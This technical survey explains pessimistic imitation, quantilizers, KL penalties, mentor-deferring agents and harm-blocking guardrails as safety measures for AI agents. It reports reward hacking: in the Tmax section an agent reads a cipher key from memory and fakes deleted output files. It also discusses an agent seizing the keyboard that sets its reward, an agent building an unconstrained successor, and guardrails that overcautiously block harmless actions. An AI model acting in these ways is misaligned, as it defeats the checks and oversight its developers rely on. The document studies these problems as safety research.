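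Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) found that when a new task has many solutions, training on a model's own outputs favours those with a low KL divergence from the original model. This could steer training away from strange solutions that need large changes. The result is less reassuring about the policy in the theorem, because that policy also has a low KL divergence from the imitator.

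Another objection, from a commenter on LessWrong, is that keeping an AI's behaviour close to people's stops working as soon as someone wants the AI to do what people can't. A second commenter replied that if past rewards are a good enough guide to a new situation, past behaviour may be as well. The first disagreed, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues concede that strong regularization could limit an agent's abilities. They expect their proposed alternative to allow performance somewhat above the human level while avoiding catastrophe.

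### Do developers still use a KL penalty?

When Cohen and colleagues published the paper at a conference in July 2025, its abstract described all cutting-edge language models as KL-regularized to a predictive base model. By 2026, many developers had dropped the KL penalty for reasoning models and agents.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty is still useful in RLHF because it keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that developers have moved from adjusting the penalty during training to using a small fixed penalty or, for many reasoning models, none.

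*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, gives speed as the reason for removing the penalty from the model's reasoning training. According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. GLM-5's last training stage does pull the model back towards earlier versions of itself, but this is meant to recover lost skills, and some of those versions had already been through reinforcement learning.

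Other recent methods use the penalty for reasons unrelated to rare harms. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains a model to write database queries. Without a penalty, the variety of the model's outputs fell sharply within 40 training steps, so *ReToolSQL* starts with a small penalty, reduces it after 40 steps, and removes it after 80. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses a penalty weight of 0.1 in almost all of its applications.

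Many developers of agents now limit a different kind of drift, measured from a recent version of the agent instead of from a trusted policy. *Tmax* (2026) describes agents that carry out tasks on the command line. Their training ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them. This keeps each update small and training stable, but over 500 updates the agent could still move a long way from where it started. Lambert, who worked on the project, reports that a small penalty for moving away from the starting model made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final method sets the penalty to zero.

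The theorem about imitators doesn't apply directly to training without a penalty, but such training has no relative harm bound anyway, so its safety has to come from something else, such as the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers some support for relying on the reward. Agents trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but agents trained with a reward model that had been trained to be pessimistic did better without the penalty.

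Lambert argues that the penalty matters less when a program can check whether an answer is correct, because such rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones. These checks can still have gaps. In the first version of the Tmax dataset, an AI judge found that 76 percent of 14,601 tasks had checks too weak to show that the agent had completed them. The researchers repaired most of these tasks, and training on the repaired versions gave better results.

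A light inspection of the trained agent still found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program's memory. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, made placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. The researchers didn't compare how often agents cheat with and without a KL penalty, so these cases don't show that a penalty would have prevented the cheating.

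## Imitators that underestimate the demonstrator and ask for help

A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its hypotheses, so a few hypotheses can give a dangerous action some probability, which an optimizer can then amplify. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe an imitator that instead gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns it, and lets the demonstrator act with the probability left over. They adapted this idea from an earlier reward-seeking agent by Cohen and Hutter.

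### How the imitator chooses an action

The imitator keeps a posterior weight for every model of the demonstrator on its list. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight.
2. It forms a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is a small positive number.
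3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the imitator queries the demonstrator, who chooses the action.

The posterior changes only when the demonstrator chooses, so the imitator's own actions never count as evidence about the demonstrator.

The earlier learner has two models of the engineers. After reading three plans that keep a spare line in service, it gives the first a weight of 0.85 and the second 0.15. With α = 0.01, both models are in the top set.

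| | Keep the spare line | Omit it | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 10% | |
| Second model | 50% | 50% | |
| Imitator's own choice | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Total after queries, if the first model is true | 86% | 14% | |

Averaging the two models would have given omission a probability of 16 percent. If the engineers answer the next five queries by keeping the line, the second model's weight falls below 0.01 and that model leaves the top set. The imitator then copies the first model exactly and stops asking for help.

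The table also shows that the imitator can still exceed the demonstrator's probabilities. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. But the demonstrator may choose the same action when queried, which adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability. The total is therefore at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's probability. In the example, the engineers omit the line 10 percent of the time and the total is 14 percent, or 1.4 times as much.

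These factors multiply over a sequence of decisions. In the earlier example of six power lines, a factor of 1.4 every day would make blackouts about 7.5 times as common (1.4⁶). Safety over a long period therefore depends on how quickly the queries become rare.

### The theorems and their constants

Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cover a single lifetime with no restarts, in any environment, but assume that the true demonstrator is on the imitator's list of models.

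Let w be the true model's prior weight and n the number of available actions, and define

S = (n/α³)(24/w + 12).

The main results are:

- Limited querying: the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most S.
- Truth in the top set: the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- KL bound: given that the true model stays in the top set, the imitator's KL divergence from the demonstrator over t steps is at most S^(1/3) t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w) nats.
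- Preserving unlikeliness: suppose an event in the first t steps would have probability b if the demonstrator always acted. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most t²S/(27(ln z − ln ln(1 + z))³), where z = (t²S/(27b))^(1/3).

The second result holds because the reciprocal of the true model's weight never rises on average. In the example, the true model starts with a weight of 1/2, so the reciprocal is 2. The engineers keep the line 90 percent of the time, which lowers the reciprocal to 1.556, and omit it 10 percent of the time, which raises it to 6. The average is 0.9 × 1.556 + 0.1 × 6 = 2. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most an α/w chance of ever growing from 1/w to 1/α.

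The factor of 1/α³ in S comes from the top set. The weighted average of the leading models converges on the truth, but a model with weight α in that average can be about 1/α times as far off as the average. Squaring this error gives a factor of 1/α², and the top set can contain up to 1/α models, which gives the remaining factor of 1/α. This bounds the squared disagreement at the steps where the demonstrator acts. Since the demonstrator acts with probability θ, the bound on querying involves θ³ instead of θ².

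A limit on the sum of cubes still allows infinitely many queries. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the expected number of queries would grow without limit.

The last two results also require the environment and the demonstrator to respond the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. They wouldn't apply to engineers who became careless because the software was handling most of the plans.

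### A travel agency with half a million models

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem. The demonstrator finds restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. For each request, she decides whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and a photogenic setting. She says yes to each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Each of the 12 unknown probabilities has three possible values, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 models.

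A client quits if the recommendations favour some other set of probabilities by more than 100 to 1. Some clients also quit the first time a certain feature is missing.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried the demonstrator an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients make requests on three-eighths of the steps, so the demonstrator handled about 4 percent of the requests.

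The imitator was still cautious at step 1,000 of one run. The demonstrator would have chosen one combination of features for the second client 22 percent of the time. Models in the top set estimated that probability at between 11 and 44 percent, and the imitator used the lowest estimate, so it had only an 11 percent chance of choosing the combination without asking for help.

### What the bounds give in numbers

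Suppose there are two actions, the true model has a prior weight of 0.01, and α is 0.0001. Then S is 2 × 10¹² × 2,412, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. To find out which events the last theorem covers over 100 steps, we can use an inequality from its proof. If p is the event's probability under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set, then

b ≥ p exp(−(t²S/p)^(1/3)).

Setting p = 1 shows that the theorem limits p only if b, the demonstrator's probability, is below exp(−(t²S)^(1/3)). Here t²S is 4.8 × 10¹⁹ and its cube root is 3.64 million, so b has to be below about exp(−3.6 million), which has roughly 1.6 million zeros after the decimal point.

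A much simpler argument gives a better result. Since θ can't exceed 1, each step at most doubles an event's probability relative to the demonstrator. Over 100 steps the factor is at most 2¹⁰⁰, which limits any event with b below about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The theorem covers more events than this only after about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ steps, or around 460 million years at one decision per second.

In the following table, α is always one hundredth of w, so the true model has at most a 1 percent chance of ever leaving the top set.

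| Prior weight of the true model | α | Over 100 steps, the theorem covers only events with b below | Steps during which the query bound allows constant querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | exp(−21,000) | 1 billion |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | exp(−3.6 million) | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | exp(−780 billion) | 4.8 × 10³¹ |

The KL bound is just as loose. With w = 0.01, it allows a divergence of 3.7 million nats over 100 steps, but a factor of at most 2 per step already limits the divergence to about 70 nats.

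The 1 percent is also a problem by itself, because it is 10,000 times the engineers' blackout rate. Reducing it to one in a million with w = 0.01 would require α = 10⁻⁸, which would make S 10¹² times larger.

The theory is more useful for events that the demonstrator would never cause. If the true model gives an event zero probability, the imitator can't cause it while that model is in the top set. The event's total probability is then at most α/w, however long the imitator runs.

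The toy experiment did far better than the bounds guarantee. If its models had equal prior weights, S would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow a query at every step. Even the observed number of queries, 487, doesn't explain why no client quit. The expected sum of θ equals the expected number of queries, and 1 + θ is at least 2^θ, so 487 queries correspond to a factor of at least 2⁴⁸⁷ over the whole run. In the comments on a 2021 post about the work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen was 75 percent confident that the bound on catastrophes was loose because of the proof technique, not the algorithm.

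### Choosing α when nobody knows the prior

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight. Designers don't know that weight, and the paper gives no general method for estimating it. Setting α too high could exclude the true model, but lowering it leads to more queries. If α shrinks in proportion to w, then S grows roughly as 1/w⁴.

Designers could start with a period in which the demonstrator always acts, then use the resulting posterior as the new prior. The true model's weight rises exponentially if each step rules out half of the wrong models, but it hardly rises if the wrong models each disagree with the truth only once, at different steps.

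The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar worst case in the comments on Cohen's post. Suppose there are N equally likely models of a person, and each wrong one matches the person except for one catastrophic error. At each of N decisions, some model disagrees with the others. The imitator can't tell whether that model is wrong or is the only correct one, so it has to ask every time. The number of queries grows as 1/w, whereas the total error of ordinary Bayesian prediction grows only as the logarithm of 1/w.

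Cohen agreed about the example but thought it unrealistic, because most wrong models would make a mistake early on. Christiano replied that a competent model would err very rarely. The "twins" from the theorem about Bayesian imitators are such models, since they match the engineers until some new event. For the minimum-probability imitator, a twin in the top set causes a query instead of a catastrophe, but there may be very many twins.

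Vanessa Kosoy sketched a way to reduce the number of queries when there are two actions and the models are deterministic. It assumes that the malign models together have a prior weight of at most ε and the true model has a prior weight of at least δ. The learner discards models with a prior weight below δ. It takes an action if all the surviving models predict it, or if those that do outweigh the others by more than ε. Otherwise it queries. At first, each query removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each one removes at least one model, so the total number of queries is about log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

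If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, this is around a thousand queries instead of a million. Christiano agreed that the sketch solved the problem in the deterministic case, but thought ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

### When the true demonstrator isn't on the list

Without realizability, these guarantees can fail, and more data can make the imitator less safe. In the earlier case where the engineers keep the spare line in 70 percent of plans, both models are in the top set at first, and the imitator chooses to omit the line 10 percent of the time, below the engineers' 30 percent. After roughly 65 queries, only the 50 percent model is left in the top set, so the imitator omits the line half the time and never asks again.

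Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best available model of the demonstrator rarely causes it, but they leave the proof to others. In the example, the best available model omits the line 1.67 times as often as the engineers do, and the imitator ends up omitting it at the same rate as the model.

### Restraining an optimizer

An imitator only tries to match the demonstrator, but the same probabilities can also restrain an agent that seeks a high score. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues propose them as the base for a KL limit. Let β_min(a) be the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to a. While the true model is in that set, β_min(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action, so

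KL(P‖τ) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/τ(a)) ≤ Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/β_min(a)) = KL(P‖β_min).

Any limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator therefore also applies to its divergence from the demonstrator. With this imitator, adding a twin to the top set can only lower an action's probability, whereas a twin could raise the probability of a dangerous policy with an ordinary Bayesian imitator. The paper describes the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

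The company must update the posterior only on the engineers' choices, as the original algorithm does. If the agent's actions counted as evidence about the engineers, a run of unusual actions could remove the true model from the top set.

This removes the error that learning introduces but not the weakness of KL divergence itself, so a limit of 4.6 nats still allows the earlier worst case, a blackout in 38 percent of plans.

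A quantilizer gives a stronger guarantee. The company can use β_min in place of β, giving the highest-scoring plans a probability of β_min(a)/q each until the probabilities sum to 1. While the true model is in the top set,

P(a) ≤ β_min(a)/q ≤ τ(a)/q, so E_P[C] ≤ E_τ[C]/q.

This is the same bound as for a quantilizer with an exact base. Using β_min also prevents the failure in the earlier example, where a quantilizer with q = 0.001 always chose a blackout plan that the engineers would never write. If the true model is in the top set, β_min is zero for such plans, so the quantilizer never chooses them.

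The chance that the true model is missing adds to this. If one in a million of the engineers' plans blacks out the city, the agent's overall blackout probability is at most 0.000001/q + α/w. With q = 0.01, the first term is one in 10,000. If the list contains a billion equally likely models, α has to be 10⁻¹³ for the second term to be equally small. Expected cost has no such overall limit, because nothing restricts the agent's choice of plan if the true model is missing.

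### What refusals cost

The values of β_min sum to 1 − θ, which may be too little probability for the agent to act. If the sum is below q, the quantilizer has to query with some remaining probability r. Including the plans the engineers choose when queried, its density ratio is at most 1/q + r, which is no more than 101 for q = 0.01.

Refusals can become very common in long plans. Suppose the lowest probabilities sum to 0.9 at each decision, and the company multiplies them to get β_min for a whole plan. The probabilities of all 100-decision plans then sum to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have to ask the engineers for a plan 99.7 percent of the time. Taking the minimum over whole plans instead leaves at least as much probability.

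A KL limit has the same problem. An agent that never refuses must diverge from β_min by at least −ln(1 − θ) at each step. This minimum is 0.51 nats when θ = 0.4 and infinite when the top models agree on nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the agent to decline to act, ideally with a person taking over. Designers can encourage the agent to act when possible by giving interrupted histories a utility of zero.

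Waiting for a person can be harmful. Christiano wondered whether all the aligned systems might stop and wait for help at the same moment. In a heatwave unlike any on record, every agent on the power network might query the engineers when they were busiest. A LessWrong commenter on the paper by Cohen and colleagues also wondered what the imitator would ask about a task that people don't know how to do.

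### Can an ensemble replace the top set?

Cohen and colleagues say that finding a practical approximation to the pessimistic imitator is an open problem. They suggest that an ensemble of separately trained models may be progress towards one. But if catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

The limits transfer to the demonstrator even without a perfect model, as long as at least one ensemble member doesn't overestimate the demonstrator's probability of taking each given action. This can be a different member for each action. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives a similar condition for reward models. Taking the lowest predicted reward prevents over-optimization as long as one member doesn't overestimate the true reward. If every action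 has a member that overestimates its probability by a factor of at most κ, a quantilizer's ceiling is κ/q.

Models trained on the same plans may share the same errors. If ten models each had an independent 50% chance of overestimating a dangerous plan, all ten would do so about once in a thousand times, but if their errors were identical, all ten would do so half the time. The proxy also searches for high-scoring plans, so it can find the rare ones that every model gets wrong.

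Several recent methods use ensembles for other purposes. *POETS* (2026) trains several language-model policies that share most of their network, using about the same memory and computation as ordinary training. It picks one policy at random to encourage exploration, so it can take a dangerous action that only one policy favors. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains imitators on altered copies of the demonstrations. This gives the correct posterior uncertainty in simple settings, but the method uses that uncertainty to make the policy try more actions, which is the opposite of underestimating their probabilities.

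*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes a more pessimistic approach. It estimates rewards from an ensemble of policies and optimizes the lowest estimate, which guards against errors in the reward but not in a model of trusted behaviour. Robotics researchers also use ensembles to decide when to call for help. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) lists methods that rely on disagreement between models, unfamiliar situations or estimated risk. These signals can save a person's time, but disagreement alone doesn't cap the probability of each action.

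*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents the practical algorithm most similar to the imitator. In its simplest form, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts that answer with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives it, divided by the average over all the models; otherwise it abstains. The probability of returning a given answer is then exactly the lowest probability any model gives that answer, as in the imitator's rule. The algorithm never has to list all possible answers, because it needs only each model's probability for the one it drew.

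For every kind of harm, the simplest form is at most as risky as the safest model, even if no model matches a demonstrator. The safest model can differ between blackouts and oil spills, and nobody has to know which it is. A quantilizer based on the same minimum would cause each kind of harm at most 1/q times as often as the safest model for that harm. The ensemble still fails if every member gives a dangerous plan too much probability.

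More general versions compare the result with the average risk of the s safest models and make up to R attempts, which raises the ceiling on risk to R times that average. Suppose two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, meaning that if we take the lower of their two probabilities for each answer and sum over all answers, we get 0.2. The chance of abstaining is then at most 0.9 to the power of R. It takes 22 attempts to bring this bound below 10 percent, so the ceiling on risk is 22 times the average of the two safest models.

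Even harmless language models may overlap far less than this on long texts, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) avoids abstaining by eventually returning one of the rejected answers, but this removes the chance to ask a person. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap when the possible answers are tightly constrained. The minimum rule might therefore be more useful to a company whose agent only approves or rejects maintenance plans than to one whose agent writes them.

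## Agents that plan for the worst plausible world and defer to a mentor

The minimum-probability imitator descends from an agent that Cohen and Hutter described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. That agent is cautious about how the world works, rather than about what a person would do. It seeks reward, so it can do better than the people it learns from. It hands control to a mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every plan of its own could turn out worthless.

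### Choosing by the worst plausible world

The agent keeps a posterior weight for each world-model on its list. A world-model assigns a probability to each observation and reward given everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a plan's value is its expected average reward, with later steps weighted less.

At each step, the agent ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. In this section, β means this fraction, as in the paper, and not the base distribution. The agent then finds each plan's lowest value under these models and picks the plan whose lowest value is highest.

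Suppose the electricity company's agent has three world-models and is comparing its usual maintenance plan with a new one.

| World-model | Weight | Value of the usual plan | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Second | 8% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Third | 2% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Lowest value if β = 0.95 | | 0.55 | 0.10 |

An agent that averaged over the models would choose the new plan. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 considers the first two models and keeps to the usual plan. If β were 0.85, it would consider only the first model and switch to the new plan.

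To decide whether to query the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to their posterior weights. It calculates the value of letting that mentor act in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the next action. In the example, a mentor value of 0.90 would exceed the agent's worst-case value by 0.35. If the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 17.5 percent. It always defers if even its best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

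### Matching the mentor in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit and the probability of a query approaches zero. Both results assume that the true world and the true mentor are on the agent's lists, and that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive level.

The proof depends on the leading models eventually agreeing. As observations come in, each world-model either loses all its weight or comes to match the true world's predictions about the course the agent is following. If the mentor could keep getting more reward than the agent, the random draws would keep selecting models in which the mentor does so. The agent would then keep querying the mentor and so learn what the mentor can achieve.

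Neither result limits how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite-time performance bound for agents in fully general environments. Total lost reward can't be bounded there, because a single action can lead into an inescapable trap. Researchers have since bounded the number of mentor queries in finite time, under various assumptions.

The authors hope the agent will outperform a human mentor, but they argue for this only informally. An agent with β = 0.99 should act on most patterns that are at least 99 percent likely to be real, given its observations, and people often miss such patterns.

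### The world where reward stops

The main safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. An event E is a condition on the history and the action that someone is now taking, such as "every line into the city is switched off". A program must be able to check the condition within the computing time and memory that the agent's world-models may use. Let w be the prior weight of the true world-model. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is then at most

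(1 − β)/(c × w),

where c is a positive number that depends on E.

The proof adds a twin of the true world, similar to the twins that undermine a Bayesian imitator. The twin matches the true world until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. The number c is the twin's prior weight divided by w.

As with the earlier twins, the ratio of the twin's weight to the true model's stays at c until E happens. The leading models have a combined weight above β, so the others have less than 1 − β in total. The twin is therefore a leading model whenever its weight exceeds 1 − β, which happens when the true model's weight exceeds (1 − β)/c.

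An action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any other plan with a positive worst-case value and defers to the mentor if there is none, so it does not cause E in either case.

So the agent can be the first to cause E only if the true model's weight has at some point fallen to (1 − β)/c or below. As in the proof for the imitator, the reciprocal of this weight never rises on average. It starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches c/(1 − β) is at most (1 − β)/(c × w).

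The true model's weight doesn't depend on the event. As long as the weight stays above (1 − β)/c, the agent respects precedent for every event whose twin has a ratio of at least c. The company doesn't have to list these events, and the failure probability doesn't grow with their number.

The mentor doesn't have to recognize a disaster in advance. Engineers who never switch off the last line into a city can protect it even if they couldn't tell that a proposed series of a hundred switching operations would cut the city off. Systems in which a person watches the agent and vetoes bad actions do require that person to recognize disasters in advance.

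### How much of the posterior the agent can ignore

Suppose the true world has a prior weight of one in a million, c is 0.001, and the company tolerates a 1 percent chance of failure. Then

1 − β = 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.000001 = 10⁻¹¹,

so the agent can ignore only one part in 100 billion of its posterior. The 1 percent covers the agent's whole lifetime, not each plan. For comparison, engineers who cause a blackout with one plan in a million have about a 1 percent chance of causing at least one in 10,000 plans.

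| Prior weight of the true world | c | Tolerated chance of failure | Required 1 − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.001 | 1% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One in a million | 0.001 | 1% | 10⁻¹¹ |
| One in a million | 0.001 | One in a million | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.001 | 1% | 10⁻³⁰⁶ |

The last row assumes a prior based on program length and a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, which is very short for a power network. Under such a prior, a c of 0.001 also allows only about ten extra bits to describe the event. If the twin needed 50 extra bits, the required 1 − β in the second row would fall to about 10⁻²³.

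Cohen and Hutter think the prior weight is a smaller obstacle than it seems. As with the imitator, the mentor could raise it by acting alone at first. But this doesn't help against models that differ from the true world only in situations that haven't occurred yet.

These values of β also weaken the case that the agent can outperform people, which assumed 99 percent pessimism. With 1 − β at 10⁻¹¹, the agent can rely on a pattern only if it is 99.999999999 percent sure of it. It may soon be that sure of a pattern it sees every day. If each observation halves the odds that the pattern is a coincidence, 37 observations are enough, starting from even odds. But however many other plans the agent observes, it can't become sure enough that an untried plan is safe, because the twin in which that plan ends all reward predicts those observations correctly too, so the agent has to wait for the mentor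 to try the plan first.

### After the first time

Once an event has happened, the theorem no longer restricts it. If an engineer switches off every line into a city for a planned test at three in the morning, that sets a precedent, and the agent could later switch them all off at noon. "Every line is switched off in the daytime" may still be unprecedented, but it takes a longer program to describe, so its c is smaller and the protection against it is weaker. A quantilizer's cost bound, by contrast, applies however often a harm has occurred.

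The theorem also doesn't restrict what the mentor does while in control. If the agent defers to an engineer because of a heatwave, and the engineer then causes a blackout, the blackout doesn't violate the theorem. The theorem also allows events that chance completes, such as a blackout that occurs when a storm brings down the last line after the agent has switched off the rest. To cover the storm case, E has to describe the agent's part, for example "only one line is left in service during a storm warning".

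Cohen and Hutter give a simple example in which an increasingly pessimistic agent does not become indistinguishable from its mentor. The mentor chooses between two actions, heads and tails, by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. The agent must eventually do at least as well as the mentor from every point in time, counting early rewards more than late ones. Cohen and Hutter prove that it must therefore choose heads more than half the time in the long run. If each step counts 10 percent less than the one before, their proof shows that the agent chooses heads at least 51 percent of the time. Both results hold for every β.

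Let E be the event that an observer, who is testing for a slight bias towards heads, becomes 99 percent sure that the coin isn't fair. If the mentor always acted, E would probably never happen. With the agent, E is certain to happen eventually. This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, because if β is high enough, the agent will probably avoid the action that convinces the observer, and one of the mentor's own fair flips will do it instead. The agent can therefore bring the world close to an unprecedented event and leave the last step to the mentor.

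In this example the difference is welcome, because heads gives a higher reward. But the agent could favour a harmful action in the same way. If engineers postpone a safety inspection on one day in a hundred, the agent has a precedent for postponing one. A very pessimistic agent should avoid thirty postponements in a row, because that would be a new event with a short description, but it could still postpone inspections far more often than the engineers do.

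Cohen and Hutter also sketch why pessimism might stop an agent from taking control of its own reward. In their example, an operator types in the agent's reward, and two world-models fit the data. The reward is whatever number someone types in the first model, and the operator's satisfaction with the agent in the second. Seizing the keyboard would earn a lot in the first and very little in the second, so its worst-case value is low. An ordinary Bayesian agent might try it anyway, to find out which model is right. Cohen and Hutter regard this argument as a motivation for pessimism and don't claim to have settled the matter.

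No one can run the agent as defined, except with very simple lists of models. The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the true world is among the agent's models, since the proof starts from the true world's prior weight.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a stronger safety theorem for a simpler agent. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, trying anything new can therefore gain the agent little but, by its prior, could lose it a great deal.

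This agent maximizes ordinary expected value over all its models instead of selecting the leading ones, and defers to a mentor whenever that value is −1 or lower. It also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor, less often over time, to learn from what the mentors do.

Let p be the probability, according to the agent, that every reward from now on will be −L. Its expected value is then at most

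(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p,

which is −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor.

The agent uses the Solomonoff prior over worlds instead of demonstrators. Each world again has a twin in which the event E causes permanent disaster. If a program of K bits can recognize E, then when E first happens these twins together have at least 2^(−K−d) of the total weight, where d is a constant. An L of about 2^(K+d) is therefore enough to ensure that the agent is never the first to cause E. Each extra bit in that program doubles the required L.

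The bound no longer depends on the true world's weight, because the proof adds up the twins of all worlds instead of relying on the true world's twin. The theorem also has no failure probability, and it covers early repetitions of E as well as the first occurrence. If L is 1,000 times the required value, only a mentor can cause any of the first 36 occurrences of E.

Raising L makes the agent more conservative, and the paper's upper limit on the expected number of safety deferrals grows in proportion to L. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If no mentor can achieve something and it has a short description, the agent won't be the first to achieve it. The agent might also build a successor that lacks its constraints, and a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop that successor.

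The exact agent is uncomputable, so a real one would have to estimate its expected value with a learned predictor. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) works out how much margin this requires. Suppose the predicted probabilities of what would happen under any policy are off by at most b in total variation distance. Returns range from −L to 1, so the estimated values are off by at most (L + 1)b. The agent can allow for this error by deferring whenever its estimate is within (L + 1)b of the threshold.

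With L = 999 and b = 0.0005, the agent would defer at −0.5 instead of −1. With b = 0.002, the threshold would rise to 1, so the agent would always defer. A larger L therefore requires a more accurate predictor. The error limit must also hold for every policy the agent might choose, and according to the paper, it may be vacuous for policies that the training data cover poorly. Histories that matter for safety may be rare in training.

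### A guardrail that consults cautious theories

The same kind of pessimism can restrain an agent that someone else has built. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. It blocks the action if this probability is too high under a cautious but plausible theory.

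Unlike the theorems about precedent, this approach needs a definition of harm, or at least data about it. Developers don't have to write down a rule, and they can leave an ambiguous instruction unresolved by including theories based on different interpretations of it. But if an oil spill doesn't count as harm under any of the theories, the guardrail won't block one.

The first theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that theory, and it uses the theory with the largest product. With probability 1, after enough data, that theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

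The proof relies on the true theory having the highest weight once there is enough data. If another theory has a larger product of weight and probability of harm despite its lower weight, it must give a higher probability of harm than the true theory does.

However, the theorem doesn't show when there is enough data. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 0.1 and gives a 50 percent chance of a blackout, while a false one has a weight of 0.9 and gives 10 percent. The products are 0.05 and 0.09, so the guardrail uses the false theory's estimate of 10 percent. If it blocks only risks above 20 percent, it allows the plan. Once more data shifts the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the products are 0.30 and 0.04, so the guardrail uses the true theory's estimate of 50 percent and blocks the plan.

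An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the same limit on the true theory's weight, which with probability at least 1 − δ never drops below δ times its prior weight w. This gives a first bound on the true probability of harm, which is at most the largest product divided by δw.

That bound is usually too loose to use. If w is one in a million and δ is 1 percent, the guardrail divides by 10⁻⁸. A theory with half the posterior weight and a one-in-a-million chance of harm then gives a bound of 50, which rules out nothing.

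The second bound uses a top set, which the guardrail forms by the same rule that the minimum-probability imitator uses. If the threshold α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the top set. The highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is then at least the true probability of harm, for every action at every step. In the example, α must be below 10⁻⁸.

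A low α can make the guardrail far too cautious. Suppose a false theory agrees with the true one about everything observed so far, but predicts a blackout if the crews service two particular substations on the same day. If its prior weight was a thousandth of the true theory's, that ratio holds until somebody tries the combination. With α at 10⁻⁸, the false theory stays in the top set, so the guardrail will block the combination indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate actions that turn out to be harmless.

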